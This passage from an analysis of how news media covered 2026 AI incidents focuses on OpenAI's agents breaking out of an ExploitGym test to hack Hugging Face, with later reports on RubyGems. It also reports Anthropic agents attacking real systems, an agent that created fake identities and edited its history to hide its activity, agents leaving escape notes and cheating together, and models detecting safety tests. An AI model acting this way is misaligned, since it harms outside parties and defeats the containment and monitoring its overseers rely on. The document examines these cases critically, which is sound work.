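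Testing each platform once showed that its safeguards could be beaten, but not how easily, or which company's safeguards were weakest. Even if we assume the platforms are interchangeable, four successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 51% to 100% (95% Wilson interval). GAO itself warned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said the investigators had used a paid American account, which it treats as lower risk.

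The tests were also about six months old when GAO released them. Google replied that the tests had used earlier models, and all four companies told GAO that they had since improved their safeguards. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it couldn't verify the findings. GAO had, with good reason, withheld the details needed to repeat the tests, so reporters couldn't check whether the same requests would still work in November.

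## The 2026 reports of AI agents that "went rogue" during tests

Anthropic's testers invented the engineer whom Claude blackmailed, and nobody carried out the attacks that GAO's chatbots planned. In July 2026, however, a test affected a real company. The test involved AI agents, which are models connected to software tools so they can work through a long task without a person approving each step.

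### What the two companies announced

The company was Hugging Face, a New York start-up that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and several credentials, and that "an autonomous AI agent system" had run the whole attack. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know whose agents they were. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company supposed that the attacker was using either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its restrictions or a freely downloadable one without any.

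Both guesses were wrong. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. During ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation that Anthropic also uses, OpenAI's agents had left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to find answers to the test. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and others on a stronger model that OpenAI was keeping for research. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' maximum hacking ability, so it had made them less likely to refuse such work and had left its usual safeguards off.

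Neither company used the word "rogue". Hugging Face wrote of an "agentic attacker". OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and its models "hyperfocused" on "a rather narrow testing goal". Both "rogue" and "hyperfocused" make software sound like a person, but "rogue" suggests that the system had abandoned its assigned goal, while "hyperfocused" describes a system that pursued that goal too hard.

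OpenAI's title, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", was milder than its text and left out the fact that OpenAI's models had caused the incident. Most newspapers and trade sites corrected this understatement the same day. In the health studies, by contrast, exaggeration in news stories mostly came from press releases.

### The first headlines

Before anyone knew about OpenAI's role, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) stayed close to Hugging Face's account. Axios' story the next day, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), was equally plain, but its headline mentioned only one model, though OpenAI had said more than one was involved. Three other headlines mentioned the test: PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own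 AI models broke out of testing* (2026), and Fortune's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), which added the word "secretly".

Stronger wording followed within a day. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*, emphasised the lack of human direction, which OpenAI's account supported. Other outlets attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI, including a security trade magazine in *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026) and the German broadcaster DW in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). AP's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026) opened with a comparison to science fiction and reported that OpenAI had "blamed rogue AI models". NPR used a similar headline, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Scientific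 American wrote that OpenAI "said" in a blog post that an agent "went rogue".

The phrase "go rogue" was in use before the incident. In March, an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) warned that future superintelligent AI systems "could go rogue and kill people". On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Kahn and Forlini wrote that the news would make people worry about the risk of models "going rogue".

News agencies probably did the most to spread the impression that OpenAI had used the expression "went rogue". Reuters' *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026) opens by reporting that OpenAI "said" its agent "went rogue during a security test". DW credited its story to AP, AFP and Reuters, and one of its sentences closely follows Reuters, from the agent escaping containment to its "testing goal". DW also put "tightly controlled digital testing ground" in quotation marks, as if quoting OpenAI's post, but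 the phrase in the post is "a highly isolated environment". It isn't clear which agency used "rogue" first.

The table shows where seven of the early stories first mentioned each of two facts: that this was a test, and that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards. Two of the stories are new here: *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (Claims Journal, 2026), from an insurance trade outlet, and *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), a second Fortune story.

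| Story | Headline's wording | The test | The reduced safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SiliconANGLE | "broke out of testing" | Headline | Second paragraph |
| Kahn and Forlini, Fortune | "secretly broke out" | Headline | Third paragraph |
| Claims Journal | "by mistake" | Second paragraph | Second paragraph |
| NPR | "gone rogue" | First paragraph | Fourth paragraph |
| Nolan, Fortune | "went rogue" | First paragraph | Fourth paragraph |
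| Reuters | "go rogue" | First sentence | Not mentioned |
| Fatimah, DW | "went rogue" | Second paragraph | Not mentioned |

All seven stories mentioned the test early, though seven is a small selection. They did a worse job of reporting that the safeguards had been reduced, which matters more to an ordinary reader. Without that fact, someone who uses GPT-5.6 Sol at work could think the version on their own computer might break into another company.

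Some stories with "rogue" in the headline were otherwise careful. Nolan explained in the fourth paragraph that OpenAI had turned the limits off on purpose, and in the fifth that the models had not chosen their own goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, told Nolan that a goal was set and the model "followed that goal in the cleverest way it could think of". The headline therefore gave readers a different account of the event than the article did. The phrase "by mistake" in Claims Journal was misleading in the opposite direction, because OpenAI had made a mistake in containing the agents, but the agents had planned the break-in.

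### Critics of the word

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Komaitis (2026) argued in an opinion piece, *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment*, that headlines about a "rogue" agent were "almost inevitable" and risked missing the main lesson. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that switching off safeguards "is a human decision". In his view, the agent had followed the instructions in its prompt, and describing it as acting alone eased some of the pressure on the company.

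The computer scientist Cal Newport made this argument most fully, also in an opinion piece. He wrote that a language model on its own only produces text, and that to hack anything it needs a separate control program that gives it tools and carries out its plans. ExploitGym measures how well such a combination attacks systems, and its creators had already found that agents often succeed through a flaw other than the one the testers supplied. An odd plan was therefore normal behaviour for the system, he argued, and OpenAI was at fault for letting it run without adequate limits. He told readers outside cybersecurity that "nothing fundamentally surprising or scary happened".

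Newport had good evidence about the company. He cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI used "increasingly aggressive training methods" to catch up with Anthropic, and that people had warned it about a possible "breakaway hacking incident". He also repeated the paper's report that staff were "unsurprised". Another opinion piece, *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story*, quoted more of the same sentence, which described staff as unsurprised but "completely 'freaked out'". The longer quotation is harder to reconcile with Newport's advice not to worry.

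Several later critics focused on who benefits from the framing. In *‘Going rogue’*, a Fortune opinion column, Kamal Ahmed (2026) argued that if the public believes agents act on their own, "human responsibility for what is being built dissipates". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer interviewed for AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, said that basic engineering practice would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomy let OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its models look powerful. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, blamed OpenAI for encouraging the framing by presenting its models as the main actors. OpenAI did describe them that way, writing that they "identified", "inferred" and went "to extreme lengths", although the word "rogue" came from the press.

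In October, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, an advice column by Anika Collier Navaroli, told reporters to avoid the phrase. She compared the agents to a young relative who had worked out a hotel's wifi password, which nobody would call escaping containment. The column quotes the Associated Press's September guidance to journalists, which says that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". AP asks reporters to describe a system's function and performance instead, and to name its makers and the people it might affect. Two months earlier, AP's own story had used "rogue AI models" in its opening lines.

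### Critics of the dismissal

The best-known reply is Casey Newton's opinion column in Platformer, *A big week for AI denialism*, in which he discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. In it, he answers three arguments he had seen online. Some people called the hack a marketing stunt, and Newton replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, that they had attacked a partner, and that the police were involved. Others said that agents have no intentions, and he replied that companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. The third argument was that the models had merely copied hackers from their training data, which he thought should worry people more.

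Newton's column is persuasive about the stunt theory, but the label "denialism" is too broad, because it includes people who reject the headlines and still think that a company let dangerous software loose. Glyn Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Techdirt, 2026), also an opinion piece, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait, but spends most of its length on how serious the incidents were.

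In the opinion post *Going rogue*, the Swedish commentator Haggstrom replied to a Live Science article in which Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor, pointed out that the models hadn't developed an agenda of their own. Haggstrom agreed but found the reassurance misleading. In a famous thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips causes a catastrophe because it pursues that goal with great skill and nothing restrains it. That AI hasn't "gone rogue" in Buckley's sense either. An agent that sticks to its assigned goal is reassuring only if it also respects the limits on how to reach it, and OpenAI's agents didn't.

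### What came out later

Both sides first responded with little information. In late July, according to Platformer, Reuters reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints. One of Reuters' sources also said that monitoring systems had become disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters couldn't establish whether these events were linked to the Hugging Face attack. Even so, they suggested that OpenAI had seen warnings, as the critics suspected, and that the behaviour had happened more than once, as Newton feared.

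On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and the research group Redwood published their own assessment, for which METR took no payment. Forlini (2026) covered both for Fortune in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and listed what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed. The scale was the main surprise. Techdirt quotes Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the assessment, as the source for the finding that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them had worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

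The July headlines therefore exaggerated the agents' motive with the word "rogue" and understated how many agents were involved. Reuters and Scientific American each described a single agent, and OpenAI's first statement gave no number. Cotra also had the motive wrong at first, believing that the agents wanted to steal an answer key, and later learned that they had worked out a more general way to cheat.

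Eryk Salvaggio's opinion essay *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published by Cybernetic Forests, noted that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model rather than GPT-5.6 Sol. Salvaggio also mocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing "three consecutive secret AI civilizations". Another opinion column, *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026), made a similar complaint and argued that talk of civilisations distracted from inadequate safeguards. But the coordination that Patel dramatised was real, and "hundreds of agents shared messages and cheated together" would have described it without implying a society.

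OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first treated the event mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Misalignment means behaviour that the developer did not intend. This conclusion counts against Newport's view that the system had merely done what its designers built it to do, and against Cools's remark that it had followed specific instructions. OpenAI had asked for hacking inside a test, but nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face.

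### Anthropic's disclosures

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents of its own, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Newton had called the Hugging Face attack the first publicly known case of its kind, and Hugging Face's chief executive had called it "possibly the first". Newton's wording was accurate when he wrote it, but the April incident had happened earlier. Anthropic later added a fourth such incident and published its analysis on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

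Much of the coverage missed a difference between these incidents and OpenAI's. Anthropic had told the models that they were working in a simulation but, because of a faulty set-up, had left them connected to the internet, so the agents didn't have to break out of a sealed environment. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks, titled its newsletter *AISN #78* "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic". "Escape" fits OpenAI's agents better than Anthropic's, but even for OpenAI's it could suggest that copies of the models had left the company. The newsletter's subheading was more exact, describing models that "Escape Internal Testing".

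The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Ahmed quotes, told the BBC that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". People had indeed told the agents to attack targets and had misinformed them about where they were. But Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

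A separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute did involve concealment. During the institute's tests, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake online identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Ahmed used this incident in his column against the word "rogue". It is also the strongest evidence for those who saw July as a real warning, because the institute had not specifically prompted any of the deception.

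By August the disclosures had become a running story. Newport, in an opinion post titled *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, thought the companies' uncertain finances should have been the summer's main AI news instead. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, placed three of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents at Level 2 of its loss-of-control scale, on the grounds that models had crossed their boundaries and acted against real systems without specific authorisation.

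"Rogue" mixes together several claims that the evidence supports to different degrees:

| What a reader might take "rogue" to mean | What the later evidence supports |
| --- | --- |
| The agents dropped their assigned goal and chose a new one | No. OpenAI's were still trying to do well on the test |
| They broke limits without anyone telling them to | Yes for OpenAI's. Anthropic's attacked real systems that they had been told were simulated |
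| They tried to hide their actions | Yes in some cases, including the British one, but not in Anthropic's four |
| They copied themselves to other computers, beyond their developer's reach | No |

The last row comes from the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), an opinion piece from a right-leaning think tank. It accepts that the Hugging Face case was an early example of AI that had "gone rogue", then explains that the models' parameters never left OpenAI's computers. Few of the July headlines let readers tell these meanings apart.

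### More OpenAI incidents

On 28 July OpenAI added to its statement that it was finding "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. In early September Reuters reported that thousands of agents had used an old German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers then searched for more cases, and Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites* (2026) reports that the count grew within days.

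The wiki activity dated back to at least May, and Techdirt reports that OpenAI seems to have known about it for months. Some agents had posted under a name almost identical to the site administrator's. On 11 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also reached RubyGems, a large public repository of software code. The researchers who found that incident said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called the activity "benign". These accounts conflict, so a careful story would have to give both and attribute each.

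These discoveries are hard to reconcile with the stunt theory. *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* argues that the July announcement was part of a media campaign that OpenAI has run since it announced GPT-2 in 2019, to attract investment by making its products sound dangerous. A company following that plan would have had little reason to keep quiet about the wiki. OpenAI may still have benefited from the impression of power once the story was out, and Newton treated that as the more serious form of the argument. He doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage from a model that attacks other companies.

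Some coverage of the July story became calmer over time. In the opinion piece *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, Bode noticed the change after about a week and quoted a BBC report in which security specialists described the agents as clumsy and inefficient. Although 700 agents had still got in, this description was a useful correction to talk of malevolent machines.

### The September wave

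While reporters were counting websites, coverage widened from what agents had done to whether AI would kill everyone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, triggered the change by resigning and explaining the decision in an exclusive interview with the Wall Street Journal and in posts on X. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI, a previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, citing the Hugging Face incident as one reason. By the end of the month, technology executives had reached a short agreement with the White House.

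Those developments combined different kinds of evidence. METR's investigators had examined the agents' messages and could count how many took part in the attack. Hubinger's 10% was a personal estimate, not a measurement from an evaluation. Cotra had helped investigate the attack, but her remark that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover was also a judgment. Such opinions are newsworthy because of who holds them, but readers who see all these numbers in one article need to know which ones are counts and which are opinions.

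Opinion writers disagreed about whether the press had been too credulous or not alarmed enough, and the split did not follow party lines. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, compared the disclosures to cockroaches, since seeing one usually means there are more. That prediction about undisclosed incidents had held up well by the time Futrelle wrote. He also said that agents can't feel the excitement their messages seem to express. But he moved quickly from the incidents to Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings of extinction, and the incidents are much weaker evidence for that risk.

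Walraven (2026), a critic of the industry, took the opposite line in *Doomerism does not dominate the AI debate by coincidence*, an analysis on the Belgian investigative site Apache. It argued that the warnings rested on little concrete evidence, made the technology look stronger than it is, and drew attention away from the damage AI already does to the environment. That criticism applies fairly well to the extinction forecasts but less well to the hack. In November, more than two months after METR's investigators had reported on the hack, Walraven described it as something the agents had "purportedly" done independently. The article's summary also claims that AI scientists see no need to fear superintelligence, but some do. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, had told Nolan that recent models were more inclined to "cheat, lie, and scheme".

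Walraven has little in common politically with the venture capitalists of *All-In*, who talked of a "doomer psyop", but both suspected that alarm served somebody's interests. It is reasonable to suspect motives, but in September that suspicion was a poor guide to what had happened, because outside researchers had already found many of the incidents themselves.

Television compressed the same events still further. CBS interviewed Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, on 2 August. The summary of CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* mentions that OpenAI was testing the model, but describes it as going "rogue" and hacking the firm "on its own", and doesn't mention the reduced safeguards. A later PBS NewsHour segment, Brangham and Norris's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, benefited from the August reports. Its introduction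 accurately summarises the OpenAI case, referring to "hundreds" of agents that violated restrictions "without being told to do so". It then describes the Anthropic and Meta incidents as "similar events" in which agents went rogue, so viewers would not have learned that Anthropic had told its models the targets weren't real.

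## Coverage in different countries and languages

German has no exact equivalent of "went rogue", so German-language editors needed other words for what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026. Many of them worked from one text by the German news agency dpa. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI von OpenAI spielt eigenständig Computer-Hacker* ("OpenAI's AI plays computer hacker on its own") went online at 1.19 a.m. on 22 July, within hours of OpenAI's announcement. A minute later, two other regional papers, the Rhein-Zeitung (2026) and Tageblatt (2026), published the same headline and summary.

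### One agency text in many papers

The dpa story credits OpenAI's blog post and explains that the attack grew out of an internal test on which the software tried to cheat. It doesn't mention that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, so any newspaper that ran the text unchanged also left this out. The English-language Claims Journal mentions it in a single clause.

The agency also added that the models went much further than expected, although OpenAI's post contains nothing about what the company had expected. It described the stronger model as an unreleased future version, which was a fair reading of OpenAI's phrase "pre-release model". A week later, OpenAI explained that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. That kind of clarification has to reach every paper that ran the agency's text.

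The dpa story's worst mistake is in its background paragraphs, which describe Anthropic's Fable as a slimmed-down version of Mythos that lacks its cybersecurity abilities. Fable has those abilities behind extra safeguards, but a reader of the story would think there were no safeguards to bypass.

Austria's national news agency, APA, reused much of dpa's text. In News.at's *OpenAI verübte KI-gesteuerten Hackerangriff* (2026), which carries APA's text, five of the seven paragraphs match dpa's almost word for word, including the one about Fable. This article doesn't mention the reduced safeguards either.

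*The OpenAI "rogue AI" that wasn't*, a blog post by ndurner, accuses the Austrian public broadcaster ORF of presenting ExploitGym, an academic benchmark, as a test that the whole industry often uses. ORF probably got this claim from the shared agency text, since dpa had already written it and APA, which ORF partly owns, had repeated it. The claim has some basis, since Anthropic also uses ExploitGym, but OpenAI's post doesn't support "often".

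### What the German headlines claimed

Newsrooms changed headlines more freely than text. *OpenAI gibt zu* (2026), in the Austrian daily Kurier, opens with the same sentence as APA's story. *Sorge vor außer Kontrolle geratener KI* (2026) comes from Euronews' German edition, and *Wie KI von OpenAI ausbrach und eine Firma hackte* (2026) comes from dpa's financial service. Stegmüller wrote *OpenAI und Hugging Face* for Hardwareluxx, a site for computer enthusiasts.

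| Outlet | Headline in English | Source of the story | Test in the headline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ostfriesen-Zeitung | OpenAI's AI plays computer hacker on its own | dpa | No |
| News.at | OpenAI carried out AI-controlled hacking attack | APA | No |
| Kurier, title for search engines | OpenAI admits: AI was responsible for hacking attack | Same opening as APA | No |
| Kurier, title on the page | AI broke out: OpenAI takes responsibility for hacking attack | Same opening as APA | No |
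| Euronews | Fear of AI out of control: OpenAI model hacks rival | Probably its own English story | No |
| dpa's financial service | How OpenAI's AI broke out and hacked a company | dpa | No |
| Stegmüller | ExploitGym test ends in real cyber incident | OpenAI's statement | Yes |

The News.at headline has the verb *verüben*, which Germans mostly use for crimes, so it makes OpenAI sound like a deliberate attacker. Kurier's two titles differ on whether the AI or the company was responsible. None of these headlines implies that the agents had dropped their assigned goal, as the word "rogue" can. German readers therefore got a better account of the motive than many English readers did, but a worse account of the test.

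APA and Kurier both opened by reporting that OpenAI had taken responsibility for the attack, but the company had written in its post, without apologizing, that its models "drove" the incident. *Hugging Face gehackt* (2026), in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, commented that OpenAI showed no remorse and presented itself as a pioneer of cybersecurity. This reading is closer to the post, which ends by inviting security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models.

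Some newsrooms went beyond the news agencies' coverage on the first day. Kipper (2026) asked outside experts about the incident for the German broadcaster n-tv in *"Aufsehenerregend": Warum der OpenAI-Hack die Branche aufschreckt*, which ran under a line raising the question of whether this was a dam bursting or a PR stunt. Wietlisbach (2026) argued on the Swiss site Watson that the timing suited OpenAI, in *Warum der «beispiellose Cyber-Zwischenfall» für OpenAI zum idealen Zeitpunkt kommt*. According to ndurner, the weekly Die Zeit reported that the AI had decided on its own to attack, while the newspaper's security analyst, Eva Wolfangel, concluded that OpenAI had provoked the incident, knowingly or not.

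Tone could also vary widely between stories with the same origin. The dpa financial story opens by describing a nightmare scenario that has become reality. Stol.it, a German-language site in northern Italy that shares whole phrases with dpa's first story, calls the incident a test run gone wrong, in which an overeager model was harmlessly pursuing a good exam result. "Harmlessly" understates what happened, because the agents had broken into a real company.

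Coverage in other countries can't be inferred from a few days of German-language stories. French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese newsrooms have their own news agencies, including AFP, EFE, Xinhua and Kyodo, whose first versions of the story may have been better or worse than dpa's.

### How stories change as they cross borders

The word "rogue" spread most easily in coverage that didn't require translation. The Express Tribune in Pakistan ran the Reuters story with the word in its headline. Fatimah, writing in English for Germany's international broadcaster, also used it, while German papers that relied on dpa didn't.

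Translation can also blur the purpose of a test. APA called the event a *Sicherheitstest*, and German uses *Sicherheit* for both "safety" and "security". Reuters, in English, called it a "security test", which at least suggests hacking. Readers of *OpenAI's AI models escaped a safety test and hacked Hugging Face*, from India's Outlook Business, would have thought that OpenAI was checking whether its models were safe, not how well they could attack. *AI agents on the loose* (2026), from the Dutch technology site IO+, calls the test a "routine check", which makes it even harder to guess that safeguards had been lowered.

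Euronews seems to have lost information between the English and German versions of a headline in its own newsroom. The data behind its German page still contain an English title, in which OpenAI's models "broke free in test" and hacked a rival. The German headline left out the mention of a test and added fear. Both versions call Hugging Face a rival, although it mainly hosts other people's models and was working with OpenAI.

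A story can change when it is reported abroad and then returns to local readers. Medianet's *Programme von OpenAI kaperten deutsche Webseite* (2026) told German-speaking readers about the agents' use of a German wiki. The Austrian trade site ran APA's version of a Reuters report datelined San Francisco. The article kept much of the detail, naming Reuters, explaining that the agency had relied on a new study and two unnamed people, and including OpenAI's denial that its lawyers had advised against an investigation. But it never mentioned that the agents had been working on a test, only that they were trying to get round their tasks and hide their tracks.

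Rewriting can also make a story calmer. *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, a bulletin from Thailand's cybersecurity response team, ThaiCERT, cites an article in the American trade publication Dark Reading whose web address refers to a "rogue model" that "claims more victims". The Thai title mentions the test but leaves out "rogue". The bulletin also advises system administrators on authentication and network limits, and this advice hardly depends on the agents' motives.

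The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an international incident monitor that might have sorted this out, but its entry on the attack added errors. *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), which is AI-generated, dates the attack to 22 July, although Hugging Face had disclosed it on 16 July, and doesn't mention a test. The OECD warns that the monitor's content doesn't represent its official views.

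### What the cross-country studies measured

Researchers have compared AI news between countries on a much larger scale, but they have studied AI news in general, not stories about tests, and mostly English-language news. *The Many Morals of AI*, by Andrew Piper and Edie Pearman of McGill University, covers 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and 9 September 2024. The abstract describes all 12,924 articles as being about AI, but 4,000 of them are comparison articles that matched the search for "AI" and were about something else.

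Piper and Pearman estimate that 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in other regions. The shares were higher among the comparison articles, at 40.8% in North America and 14.9% to 24.5% elsewhere. On these figures, North American outlets are more negative than others about most subjects, but slightly less negative about AI than about the rest.

Piper and Pearman also had two language models extract the moral of each story and checked whether it was cautionary. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to have a cautionary moral. The gap fell to 5.0 points after they adjusted for tone, in effect comparing equally negative articles. After this adjustment, the Middle Eastern outlets no longer differed detectably from the North American ones, so the remaining gap is with the Chinese and Indian outlets.

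The drop from 15.1 to 5.0 is evidence, but not proof, that the generally negative tone of American news, rather than worry about AI, explains the difference. A story that warns about AI will usually be labeled both negative and cautionary, so adjusting for one label removes part of the other. The published prompts also ask how a story presents AI, not how negative the story is overall. If the same question was used for the comparison articles, the 40.8% would reflect how those articles treated a passing mention of AI more than the tone of American news in general.

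Ittefaq and colleagues, who compared 12 countries in 2025 with older automated methods, also found North American coverage relatively negative, according to Piper and Pearman. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* describes a study by Carma, a media-monitoring firm, of 12,000 articles from 37 markets in 2025, in which 57% of coverage was positive. The two results are compatible, because one region can be more negative than the others while most coverage is still favourable. Carma also found that European outlets were more cautious than those in the Middle East and North Africa, and that chief executives were the most visible commentators.

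Two other studies compare the harms reported in the news. The first, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 42,853 articles from 27 countries, again in English. Harms to society came up most often, and existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead only of environmental ones. The articles date from before November 2024, so the ranking may have changed since the incidents of 2026.

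The same team's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* covers the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles but only 25.1% of Israeli ones. The share covering failures and safety problems of AI systems, the category closest to evaluations, was highest in Israel, at 21.4%, and was 20.0% in the US. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had listed, partly because of paywalls, so the sample leans towards free websites.

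They also compared American outlets by political leaning. Misuse of AI appeared in 43.1% of articles in right-wing outlets and 36.2% in left-wing ones, but often with different concerns. Right-wing outlets worried that governments would make AI "woke", and left-wing outlets worried that it would spread far-right propaganda. Coverage also differed in the category that includes test results. Left-wing outlets tended to write about AI's weaknesses, such as guardrails that break easily, while right-wing outlets tended to write about dangerous abilities and human extinction.

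Allaham and colleagues chose English partly so that they could check the articles themselves. Their "global" sample therefore contains only what outlets in 27 countries publish in English, often for foreigners, business readers or an educated minority. *News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence in Online News* (2026), which compares 44 stories from Al Jazeera English, Singapore's CNA and CNN, also covers only English-language news. *News, Society, and Democracy* (2025), a conference paper on four news outlets in the Arab region, notes that most research on how the news frames AI concerns Western countries.

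Some studies cover news in other languages. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) lists a study of how five Spanish newspapers covered the launch of ChatGPT, and one of how newspapers in eight European countries, six of them not English-speaking, covered digital technology at work. The German study of sources by Grittmann and colleagues is another example. None of these studies tracks a test result from one language into another.

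### Chinese outlets and tests of Chinese models

The limits of English-only research matter most for China. The Chinese part of Piper and Pearman's sample consists of 986 AI articles from the South China Morning Post and 700 from China Daily. China Daily is a state newspaper, and the Post is a Hong Kong paper bought in 2016 by Alibaba, a Chinese technology company with its own AI models. Both have many readers abroad, so their coverage can't show what Chinese-language technology sites publish for readers in China about tests of Chinese models.

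Ownership could also explain some of the study's results. China had the lowest rate of cautionary messages both before and after the adjustment for tone. Piper and Pearman attribute regional differences largely to journalistic conventions, but a state newspaper and a newspaper owned by an AI developer both have other reasons to prefer stories about innovation. Separating these explanations would require comparing independent and state-controlled outlets in the same language, which isn't possible with a sample of two newspapers.

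In June 2026, Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, reported that several Chinese models could tell when they were being tested and changed their answers. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) covered this for The Next Web, a European technology site, and linked to a story in the South China Morning Post. The web address of the Post's story begins with "US models", which suggests that its headline compared the two countries, while The Next Web's headline mentions only Chinese models.

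American models also behave differently when they think they are being tested, as Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's blackmail scenario. Without that comparison, the finding seems to apply only to Chinese models. The Next Web's summary also reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on "evaluation awareness". Readers can't interpret that figure without knowing how the laboratory measured awareness and what American models scored on the same scale.

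Few readers of the first reports on the Hugging Face incident would have known that it also involved a Chinese model. ndurner explains that commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines. OpenAI's post referred only to Hugging Face's "own open-source models", and the dpa and APA stories didn't mention the investigators' models.

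## What news coverage does to public understanding

Most of the stories described so far left something out, but an omission matters only if it changes what readers think. Someone who reads "AI can hack most offices" may worry more about AI. They may also believe that AI is better at hacking than it is, or not realise that the testers had supplied a password. Worry and misunderstanding can occur separately, since an accurate story can frighten people and a calm reader can still misunderstand a test.

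Researchers have run large experiments on worry about AI and many surveys of what people expect it to do, but they have done much less work on whether readers understand what a test showed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, which record opinions without showing what caused them. Only 12.4%, about 31 studies, used survey experiments, which show different material to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. About eight analysed news coverage.

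### Whether coverage makes people worry

The strongest evidence on worry about AI comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 people, all living in the US except for 1,500 British participants in the second experiment.

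One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each kind of harm. Reading five catastrophic headlines in a row raised the rating for catastrophic harm slightly, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested.

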